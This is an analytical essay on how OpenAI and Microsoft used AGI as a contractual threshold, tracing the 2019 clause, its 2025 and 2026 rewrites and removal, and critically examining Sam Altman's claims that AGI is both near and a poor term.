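# Sam Altman and OpenAI's leaders on AGI as a contractual threshold

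## What the original contract with Microsoft meant by AGI

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Altman is now its chief executive and Brockman its president. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI of broad ability at or above the human level, though definitions differ. In 2019 Microsoft, under its chief executive Satya Nadella, became OpenAI's dominant investor and took a licence to its technology. Unusually, the licence covered what OpenAI built before reaching AGI but not AGI itself.

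The provisions that set this limit became known as the AGI clause. The two companies rewrote them in October 2025 and removed them in April 2026. People who argue about the clause often conflate three separate questions: whether the word "AGI" is clear, whether any system yet qualifies as AGI, and whether a contract can depend on the term.

### Why the licence stopped short of AGI

OpenAI needed more money than a nonprofit could easily raise. In *OpenAI LP*, the March 2019 post introducing its new for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) said it needed billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Returns for investors in the arm were capped, and the cap for the first round was 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the arm.

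Microsoft's first billion dollars came four months later. In the July announcement, which Brockman wrote, OpenAI (2019) reasoned that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change the company's focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI could thus sell its intermediate results while withholding AGI itself from an investor, which its founding purpose seemed to require. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, argues that the founders expected harm to the public if a company with profit motives developed AGI. A licence that continued after AGI would have given such a company a large share in it. OpenAI had already advised investors, in a 2018 term sheet described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), to view an investment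 "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play in a "post-AGI world".

Microsoft's executives wrote little in their emails and memos about why the company agreed to the AGI clause. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through the court exhibits, found that chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief financial officer Amy Hood asked Microsoft's board for the billion dollars in June 2019. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. According to GeekWire, Hood expected Microsoft to make money mainly from OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had told colleagues in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". This doesn't prove that Microsoft dismissed the clause, but a company that thinks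 AGI is remote gives up little by signing away what comes after it.

### The definition

The 2019 contract was not public until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, reported that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

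The wording comes almost unchanged from the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018. The only difference is that the contract uses the singular "a highly autonomous system", while the Charter uses the plural "highly autonomous systems". Under the plural wording, a collection of specialised programs could qualify together, such as one for bookkeeping and another for reading X-rays. The singular seems to require one system that does all the work, though a lawyer could argue that a bundle of programs behind a single interface is also a system.

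When Brockman announced the same deal to the public, he described AGI differently. An AGI would be "capable of mastering a field of study to the world-expert level", and would master more fields than any one human. Brockman compared it to a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. His description covers learning and breadth but doesn't mention autonomy or paid work. An AI that answered any scholarly question as well as the best specialist, but did nothing unless asked, would therefore fit his description without meeting the contract's definition. An AI that ran call centres, warehouses and accounts departments better than their present staff might meet the contract's definition even if it never reached the world-expert level that Brockman described in any field.

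OpenAI later used looser wordings. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In an April court filing, OpenAI (2025) wrote of AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without specifying at what tasks. These phrases may be adequate for a mission statement, but the contract needed a threshold that two companies with opposed interests could both identify. It is fair to ask how well the contract's own definition set one.

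### Hard cases

Suppose a system outperforms people at nearly all office work but cannot do physical work. The definition makes no exception for physical work, so whether the system qualifies as AGI depends on how "most" is measured. In a hypothetical economy where office work takes up 45% of working hours but earns 60% of all pay, the system would do most economically valuable work better than people if work is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by hours. "Economically valuable" could favour pay, since pay is the usual measure of what work is worth, but it could equally just separate paid work from unpaid, so either measure is defensible.

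Counting by pay raises another difficulty. Once a machine does a task for pennies, the price of that task falls, and jobs that still need people make up a larger share of the economy's value. A board that measured by current prices might therefore find that the threshold moved further away as the technology improved. Measuring against the economy of a fixed year, say 2019, would solve the problem, but the definition doesn't specify a year.

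Some systems may do the work well only if a person checks them often. Whether such a system is "highly autonomous" depends more on why it is checked than on the fact that it is, because employers check people too. Editors read reporters' copy, and senior engineers review their juniors' code. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, the signature doesn't show that the system needs the doctor's help. But if one answer in twenty contains an error that only a specialist would catch, the system depends on the specialist, and a fair comparison has to count the specialist's time. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and a machine drafts it in minutes but the analyst then needs six hours to check it. The two together clearly beat the analyst working alone, but it is much less clear that the machine by itself does.

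"Outperforms" is also ambiguous. The humans in the comparison could be average workers or the best in their field, with or without AI tools of their own. Performance could mean quality, speed or cost. If a system's translation is slightly worse than a professional's but a thousandth of the price, many buyers would say the system outperforms the professional, while literary critics would disagree.

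The definition is clear at the extremes. On any reading, it excludes a chess program and includes a system that could take over almost any job, at a desk or in a factory, with no more supervision than a good employee gets. Systems between these are harder to classify, and if progress is gradual, AI could stay in that range for years. Contracts often use vague terms such as "reasonable" and "material", which work because a court or an arbitrator can settle disputes, but OpenAI and Microsoft had a different arrangement.

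### Who decided

CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes a statement from OpenAI's website: "The board determines when we've attained AGI". This meant the nonprofit's board, which had six members in 2023, according to Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023). The statement is OpenAI's summary, and the contract itself may have been more qualified. Musk's lawyers described the licence in the same way in a 2024 complaint against OpenAI. They objected that the board had never made such a determination, as HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non profit charter* shows.

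Because the board alone decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, the vague phrase "most economically valuable work" gave it wide freedom to declare AGI early, late or never. OpenAI's 2019 rules offered some protection against self-interest. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the for-profit arm, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. A vote to declare AGI would have been a clear case of such a conflict, because it would have ended the largest investor's access to new technology.

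Microsoft, however, held an effective veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. Under a June 2019 OpenAI memo that GeekWire describes, investors had to approve "Major Decisions", including changes of structure, payouts to partners and mergers, and Microsoft had put in 85% of the money. GeekWire does not list a finding of AGI among these decisions. But Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, also gained influence over who sat on the board that could make one. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, then took him back within days. GeekWire reported from the trial that while Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed a new board, Nadella objected to two candidates, and a person he suggested later joined. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for this advice and that the board could have ignored it.

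In August 2024, Musk asked a court to rule on whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's next models were AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence, according to legalpdf's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024). A ruling would have been the first interpretation of the definition by an outsider, but the 2026 trial did not produce one. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reported, and the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

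### What Microsoft stood to lose

OpenAI's website described an AGI system as "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Nadella confirmed the substance of this under oath in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reports his testimony that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI.

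Commentators have differed over how much Microsoft would have lost under the AGI clause. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who follows the wording through its successive versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), held that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* gives a narrower account, in which Microsoft could have gone on using existing models but risked losing all later ones. OpenAI's wording fits the narrower account better, since it excludes the AGI system and leaves the licence for earlier technology in place. TechRepublic adds that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI by itself, so even on the narrower account Microsoft would have been left with ageing models and no right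 to build their successor from the same research.

An anonymous source described milder terms, telling The Information in December 2024 that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed up to 2030, AGI or not, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Nadella testified that Microsoft's rights after AGI date from the 2025 restructuring, which suggests otherwise. His sworn testimony deserves more weight than an unnamed source's account, but he was speaking of the initial agreements, and an amendment between those and the restructuring could explain part of the difference.

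### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion

The same report by The Information revealed a second test that the companies had agreed on in 2023 but not disclosed. In the passage that Willison quotes, AGI would arrive only once OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The Information took this from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, not from the text of the contract. According to later press accounts based on unnamed sources, the test was called "sufficient AGI", and OpenAI's board was to judge it as well, though Microsoft could contest the result.

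It is unclear how the new test related to the old one. The Decoder presents the profit figure as an addition to the Charter-style definition, so that a system had to meet both, while TechRepublic presents it as an alternative. If both were required, the figure protected Microsoft, because the board could no longer end the licence merely by reading "most" generously. If either was enough, OpenAI had gained a second way to end the licence. The word "only" in The Information's passage suggests that both were required. The timing does too, since Microsoft was investing another $10 billion that year and had good reason to want firmer protection.

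Profit is an imperfect measure of capability. A system that did most paid work better than people ought to be able to earn enormous sums, but large profits would not show that a system was general. A narrow product with a huge market, such as a system for placing advertisements, might earn $100 billion. A general system might also earn very little if several rivals had equally good ones and competition pushed prices down to cost.

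The figure was also less concrete than it looks. The test required only the "ability" to generate the profits, and when the report appeared OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029. Its board would therefore have had to predict prices, costs and competitors' behaviour years ahead, which is hardly easier than deciding what counts as "most economically valuable work".

The $100 billion makes better sense as a sum owed to investors. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion for the return on its OpenAI investments. The figure appears in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from its president, Brad Smith, and is about seven times the $13 billion invested. That same month, Fortune had seen deal documents under which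 Microsoft would receive $92 billion in profits and its $13 billion back, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023). Microsoft's target was therefore the most that its contract allowed it to earn, and The Information similarly described the AGI figure as the investors' maximum profits. The two sums do not match exactly. Under the documents Fortune saw, other investors would also receive up to $150 billion, so the $100 billion must cover a smaller group or be calculated differently. But both sums mark the point at which OpenAI would have paid certain investors in full, and neither was based on what a machine can do.

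According to a footnote in Smith's memo, the permitted return was to grow by 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years, from $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the AGI threshold followed the investors' maximum, as The Information's wording suggests, it would have risen at the same rate, and a system that counted as AGI in 2025 might have fallen short in 2029 with no change in its abilities. Nadella confirmed the memo's figures in court and added that the return could just as easily have been zero. An investor facing that risk had good reason to want the contract's AGI threshold to be met only after it had been paid.

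## How OpenAI's restructuring changed and then removed the threshold

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit arm into a company with ordinary shares. Under the 2019 rules, investors had to approve any change of structure, and Microsoft had supplied most of the investment, so OpenAI needed its consent. The two companies also had to agree on how many shares Microsoft would get in place of its right to a capped sum of profits. A larger stake for Microsoft meant smaller ones for the nonprofit, the staff and the other investors. Microsoft could ask for concessions in return for its consent, and a change to the AGI clause was an obvious one.

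The talks took most of 2025. In June, Windows Central cited reports that Microsoft was holding back OpenAI's conversion while it negotiated better terms. The Financial Times had reported, according to RTÉ, that Microsoft might pause the talks if the companies could not agree on issues such as the size of its stake. Altman, who had just discussed the partnership's future with Nadella by phone, told a New York Times podcast that "there are points of tension and we certainly have those", but that overall the partnership had been "really wonderfully good for both companies". In September the companies signed a memorandum of understanding, which Microsoft (2025) described as non-binding, and in October they signed the final agreement.

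### OpenAI's posts on the new structure

OpenAI (2024) made its public case for restructuring in a post on 27 December 2024. It said it had estimated in 2019 that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. Major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI, it wrote, and investors on that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

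OpenAI defined AGI only in a footnote, where it used the singular wording of the then-secret Microsoft contract rather than the plural wording of the Charter. In the body of the post, it described its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". That description doesn't contradict the footnote, but it fits poorly with a contract in which a partner's rights change on the day one system qualifies as AGI. OpenAI did not discuss the conflict, and it mentioned Microsoft only as an early source of money and computing. Investors at that time would have gained nothing financially from AGI, and Fortune (2024) expected a conventional structure to change that.

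By May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's board had dropped part of the plan and decided that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Altman still wanted to remove the limits on investors' profits. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published with the news, he wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

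Altman evidently used "AGI companies" to mean companies trying to build AGI. The same letter calls Anthropic and xAI "AGI labs" and treats creating AGI as work still to do, so it isn't an admission that anyone had reached the threshold. The argument concerns the caps, which matter a great deal if one company might collect much of the world's income, but less if rivals compete its profits away. Competition is therefore a reason to think the caps unnecessary, but it doesn't show that they did harm. OpenAI's argument that they did harm relied on its need for capital.

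Altman could have made the same argument against the AGI clause. Withholding OpenAI's AGI from Microsoft protects the public less if Microsoft can license a comparable system from another company. But the letter does not mention the clause, and it mentions Microsoft only as one of the parties with whom talks would continue.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old structure, the nonprofit was to receive whatever remained after investors reached their caps, which might have taken until AGI or longer. Under the new one, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, immediately held shares worth about $130 billion. Taylor treated AGI as still to come but did not define it or explain who would decide when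 it had arrived. Taylor also did not mention Microsoft, whose new rights OpenAI described in a separate post that day.

### The October 2025 agreement

In the second post, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the restructuring and would hold about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. The stake consisted of ordinary shares with no cap on returns, so Microsoft would profit from AGI as a shareholder even if it lost every licence.

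The end of the caps also removed the original basis for the "sufficient AGI" test, since ordinary shares have no maximum return. The companies could have kept the $100 billion as a standalone figure, but OpenAI did not mention it in the October post.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that OpenAI did not specify. The licence excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware. The companies thereby gave up the central restriction of 2019, which had kept AGI outside the licence. AGI would instead end the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights and of Azure for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

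Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's "research IP", the confidential methods used to develop models, had a shorter term. They would last until an expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research IP also included models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use. For its other models, it excluded the architecture, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning them. After verification, Microsoft could still run and adapt OpenAI's commercial models, but it would no longer learn how OpenAI trained the next ones. If OpenAI kept its strongest model in-house, Microsoft would lose access to that too.

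OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, but would spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", apparently a ceiling on the computing power used to train them. OpenAI said these thresholds were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

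The main change to the procedure was that an independent expert panel would have to verify a declaration of AGI, which OpenAI would still make. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but it gave nobody a remedy for a late one, because the panel could not act until OpenAI declared AGI. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, describes AGI as a milestone for OpenAI and Microsoft to recognise together, but under the published terms Microsoft had no vote.

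The companies also did not publish the standard that the panel would apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that they had released no clear definition, criteria or names. If the panel could choose its own reading of a word such as "most", the outcome would depend largely on its members' views and on how they were chosen. An agreed list of tests would have given the panel a much narrower job.

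The published terms are also inconsistent about which moment counts. The revenue share and the research rights depended on verification, the compute thresholds applied before AGI was "declared", and exclusivity lasted "until" AGI. The full contract may specify whether "until" AGI meant until its declaration or its verification, which could be months apart.

Altman and Nadella did not clear this up in a joint interview about the deal on the BG2 podcast soon afterwards. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the interview showed that the two men shared neither a definition of AGI nor a timeline for it. At about the same time, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported that they would "define what that means" rather than try to "satisfy everyone with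 a definition of AGI". A company may set its own research goals this way, but the contract still required OpenAI, Microsoft and the panel to work from one definition.

### From the February statement to the April agreement

The October terms lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, according to Foley. Its cloud service, AWS, would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents.

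In a joint statement on 27 February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that none of this changed their agreement. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, in which the system keeps no memory of earlier requests. The revenue share stayed the same and covered OpenAI's income from partnerships with other cloud companies. The companies also wrote that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as did the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it. The October contract must therefore have defined AGI, but the statement does not quote the definition.

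Two months later the companies replaced the arrangement. The immediate cause seems to have had little to do with AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to offer its products on AWS, that Microsoft feared this would breach the Azure contract, and that Altman and Nadella personally negotiated the changes over several weeks.

OpenAI (2026) published the new terms on 27 April. Microsoft's licence to models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud, although they would normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, which according to The Decoder had been 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap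 and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

That last phrase is the only trace of the AGI clause in the post, which does not mention AGI, the panel or research IP. Willison, Foley and The Decoder all took the phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in force. Brockman confirmed this in September 2026 at a press briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

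The April agreement ended exclusivity on roughly the terms that verified AGI would have brought under the October agreement. Microsoft had a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI could sell its API through any cloud. The April agreement also kept the revenue-share payments going through 2030, even if OpenAI built AGI first. Each company secured a benefit that had depended on whether and when OpenAI reached AGI.

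### An example: OpenAI declares AGI on 1 January 2028

Suppose OpenAI's board declares on 1 January 2028 that a new system is AGI and, under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel verifies the declaration on 1 July. The effect on Microsoft depends on which agreement is in force.

| Microsoft's position | Original terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models made before AGI | Probably keeps them | Keeps them through 2032 | Keeps them through 2032 |
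| AGI and later models | Loses them | Keeps them through 2032 | Keeps them through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Does not extend to AGI | Ends in January or July 2028 | Ended in April 2026 |
| Research IP | No right to build AGI with it | Ends in July 2028 | Not stated |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Probably loses the share from AGI | Ends in July 2028 | Continues through 2030, up to the cap |

Under the original terms, a decision by OpenAI's board could be enough to deprive Microsoft of the new system. If the "sufficient AGI" test also applied, OpenAI would have to meet it, and Microsoft could contest the finding. If Microsoft lost, it would have older models to sell while OpenAI's other customers might be using AGI. The entry on revenue is an inference from OpenAI's statement that AGI fell outside its "other commercial terms" with Microsoft.

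Under the October terms, the declaration would hurt Microsoft much less. Microsoft could keep selling OpenAI's models, including the AGI, for five years afterward. It would lose its research rights two and a half years before they were due to expire at the end of 2030. As the post is worded, the declaration would even help Microsoft by ending the compute thresholds, which applied only before it. If the panel rejected the declaration, Microsoft would keep its revenue share, and its research rights would last through 2030.

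The October and April terms differ most in the revenue share, and which terms pay Microsoft more depends on when AGI arrives. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year, a figure used only for illustration, Microsoft would earn $5 billion under the October terms for the first half of 2028 and nothing after the panel's decision, though OpenAI might still be paying off earlier amounts. Under the April terms, Microsoft would earn $30 billion from 2028 through 2030, unless the payments reached the cap first. If nobody had built AGI by the end of 2030, the October terms would pay Microsoft more, because that share had no published end date other than AGI, while the April share stops in 2030 regardless.

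Under the April terms, a declaration would change none of the rights that OpenAI listed. Only the treatment of research IP is unclear. The companies may have kept the October provision, replaced it with a fixed date or ended Microsoft's research rights altogether. Brockman's remark counts against the first possibility, since that provision would still have made AGI a contractual trigger. Microsoft might even gain from a declaration as a shareholder. If it still held 27% of OpenAI, its stake would rise by $27 billion for every $100 billion that AGI added to OpenAI's value.

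### Commitments that still refer to AGI

A promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, separate from the Microsoft contract, still depends on AGI. OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When the AGI clause ended in April 2026, Willison noted that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019.

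This trigger is even harder to apply than the one in the contract. OpenAI must itself forecast the outcome of another company's unfinished work and judge that company's values, with no panel to check either assessment and no partner whose payments depend on the answer. The promise also seems to assume that one project will pull ahead. In Altman's "world of many great AGI companies", several might have better-than-even odds at once, and the Charter does not specify which of them OpenAI should help. At the September briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". If OpenAI ever makes that claim formally, no rival can reach AGI "before" it, and the promise will lapse unused.

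AGI also remains in the restructured company's mission. As a PBC, the company must advance that mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The duty applies both before and after AGI, so nobody has to determine when AGI arrives. In their June 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) repeated the mission and added the aim of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". They set no test or deadline for this.

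Altman told OpenAI staff that a fast "takeoff" in recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could make it advantageous to delay selling shares to the public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* describes the message, citing The Information. Some commentators have suggested that RSI is now OpenAI's new threshold. M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology column Spyglass, discussed the message in his June 2026 newsletter *Inklings #018* and referred to "OpenAI's RSI Clause" in the headline. No such clause has come to light. Altman was explaining a decision about timing that OpenAI remained free to make either way, and the message gave no other company any rights.

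RSI has more plausibly replaced AGI in how OpenAI talks about its progress. In September, after OpenAI published two pieces on RSI in a day, Willison (2026) remarked, "I think it's their new AGI". But OpenAI's stated goal for RSI is no firmer than its goal for AGI was. In 2025 Altman and Pachocki spoke of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026 they expected that AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by that date, a more modest target that leaves "significant" undefined.

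Dates and sums of money have replaced AGI in the agreements. Microsoft's licence ends after 2032, and its revenue share ends after 2030 or at the cap. The Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to substantial additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

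## Altman's argument that AGI is a poor term, and his predictions that it is near

While OpenAI and Microsoft were rewriting the AGI clause, Altman told interviewers that "AGI" was a poor term. He also told them, sometimes in the same conversation, that AGI would arrive soon. A January 2025 NDTV column called this kind of talk "doublespeak". Whether that criticism is fair depends on what he meant by AGI each time, which he often didn't specify.

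### From "matter much less" to "irrelevant marketing term"

The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Altman at the DealBook Summit in December 2024, and The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024) presents the interview in full. Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". Alex Heath of The Verge took this as an attempt to lower expectations, since OpenAI had written nearly two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". According to Windows Central, Altman also described AGI as a marker along the way and said OpenAI had left itself "some flexibility". OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft was still in force, so AGI would have mattered a good deal to Microsoft.

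A month later Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". OpenAI tracks its progress on a scale of five levels, and he said that some people would call each of them AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. Yet TIME reported that in the same interview he predicted AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He also admitted that an earlier target of 2025 had been "totally random". At about the same time, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, contrasted that confidence in January with Altman's dismissal of the term by August.

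Altman made his fullest case against the term in June 2025, at a conference held by the data company Snowflake. "The same person often will define it differently," he said of AGI (AI Magazine, 2025). Whether people declared AGI in 2026 or 2028 mattered far less to him than "this one long, beautiful, shockingly smooth exponential" of progress. The same month, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. When CNBC asked him in August whether GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, brought AGI any closer, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" (reproduced in Newsio, 2025). By September he was forecasting that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

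In December 2025, Altman suggested to Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, that AGI might already have passed, saying it "went whooshing by". Windows Central reported the remark. Altman had used the same image about a year earlier on the podcast 20VC, but Windows Central reported then that he expected the moment to come in about five years.

He went further in an interview for the Forbes profile *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future*, published in February 2026, saying "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, which quotes the profile. Later that month, in New Delhi, he said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's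 *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

In August 2026 Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. He then called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, an episode of the Sources podcast published on 1 September. He thought AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", but said that declaring it would have no significance. According to Information Age, he added that people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they had reached AGI.

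### Brockman and the "AGI era"

Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He expected people to later date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once predicted, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

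The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported flatly that Brockman said Astra qualifies as AGI, but his quoted words are more guarded. In the report that Siegler quotes, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He also described it as a "spiritual concept", echoing the word Altman had used in February. Under the October 2025 agreement, a remark like Brockman's would have raised the question of whether OpenAI had made a declaration that the expert panel must review, but the AGI clause had been removed by then, so the question needed no answer.

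### Does the argument work?

Altman has made his case in scattered remarks, but they add up to an argument:

1. People define AGI differently.
2. Their definitions put its arrival at different dates.
3. Progress is continuous, so no single date matters much.
4. Therefore AGI is not a useful term.

Altman is right that definitions differ; OpenAI alone has published several. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that "economically valuable" work, in the Charter's definition, involves a value judgement about what societies choose to reward. She also asked of OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in Scientific American, that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

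Still, many useful terms have rival definitions. The US government publishes six measures of unemployment, and economists avoid confusion by saying which one they are using. Altman suggested a similar remedy in January 2025, when he said he hoped OpenAI's five levels would give "more specific grounding" than asking whether something is or isn't AGI. Rival definitions are a better reason to define AGI more carefully, or to replace it with several narrower terms, than to keep using it undefined.

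The claim about dates also holds up, as Astra shows. Before the launch, Brockman predicted AGI within a couple of years, according to a transcript on Versolexis. He meant a still "jagged" system, uneven in its abilities, that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Astra's skill at operating ordinary software brings it close to that description. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, used a stricter standard. He told Information Age that he would be "amazed" if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. It is harder to say whether Astra meets the Charter definition, partly because OpenAI left the most relevant evidence out of its launch materials. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported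 that they contained no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work.

If two definitions of AGI differ only in how much ability they require, faster progress brings the dates on which they are met closer together. If ability doubles every year, for example, a definition that requires four times as much ability as another is met only two years later. But Brockman and Walsh differ over which abilities count. A system could improve quickly at spreadsheets while making no progress on whatever an eight-year-old finds easy, so a growth rate alone doesn't determine the gap between their dates.

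The weak point in Altman's argument is the step from continuous progress to the claim that no date matters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for criticising inflated claims about AI, defend something close to his conclusion in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that no threshold of capability will produce sudden economic effects, because organisations take years to adapt to a new technology. Businesses and governments would therefore have nothing in particular to do if a company announced that it had built AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first test showed immediately that they worked.

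Their argument is better than Altman's because it explains why the world may change more slowly than AI capability does. A smooth curve doesn't show this by itself, since steady change can have a sudden effect, as when water warms until it boils. But slow adoption also counts against Altman's forecasts, because it makes the nearness of AGI a poor guide to the next few years. AI research is an obvious exception because a laboratory can use its own models immediately. OpenAI said that earlier models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

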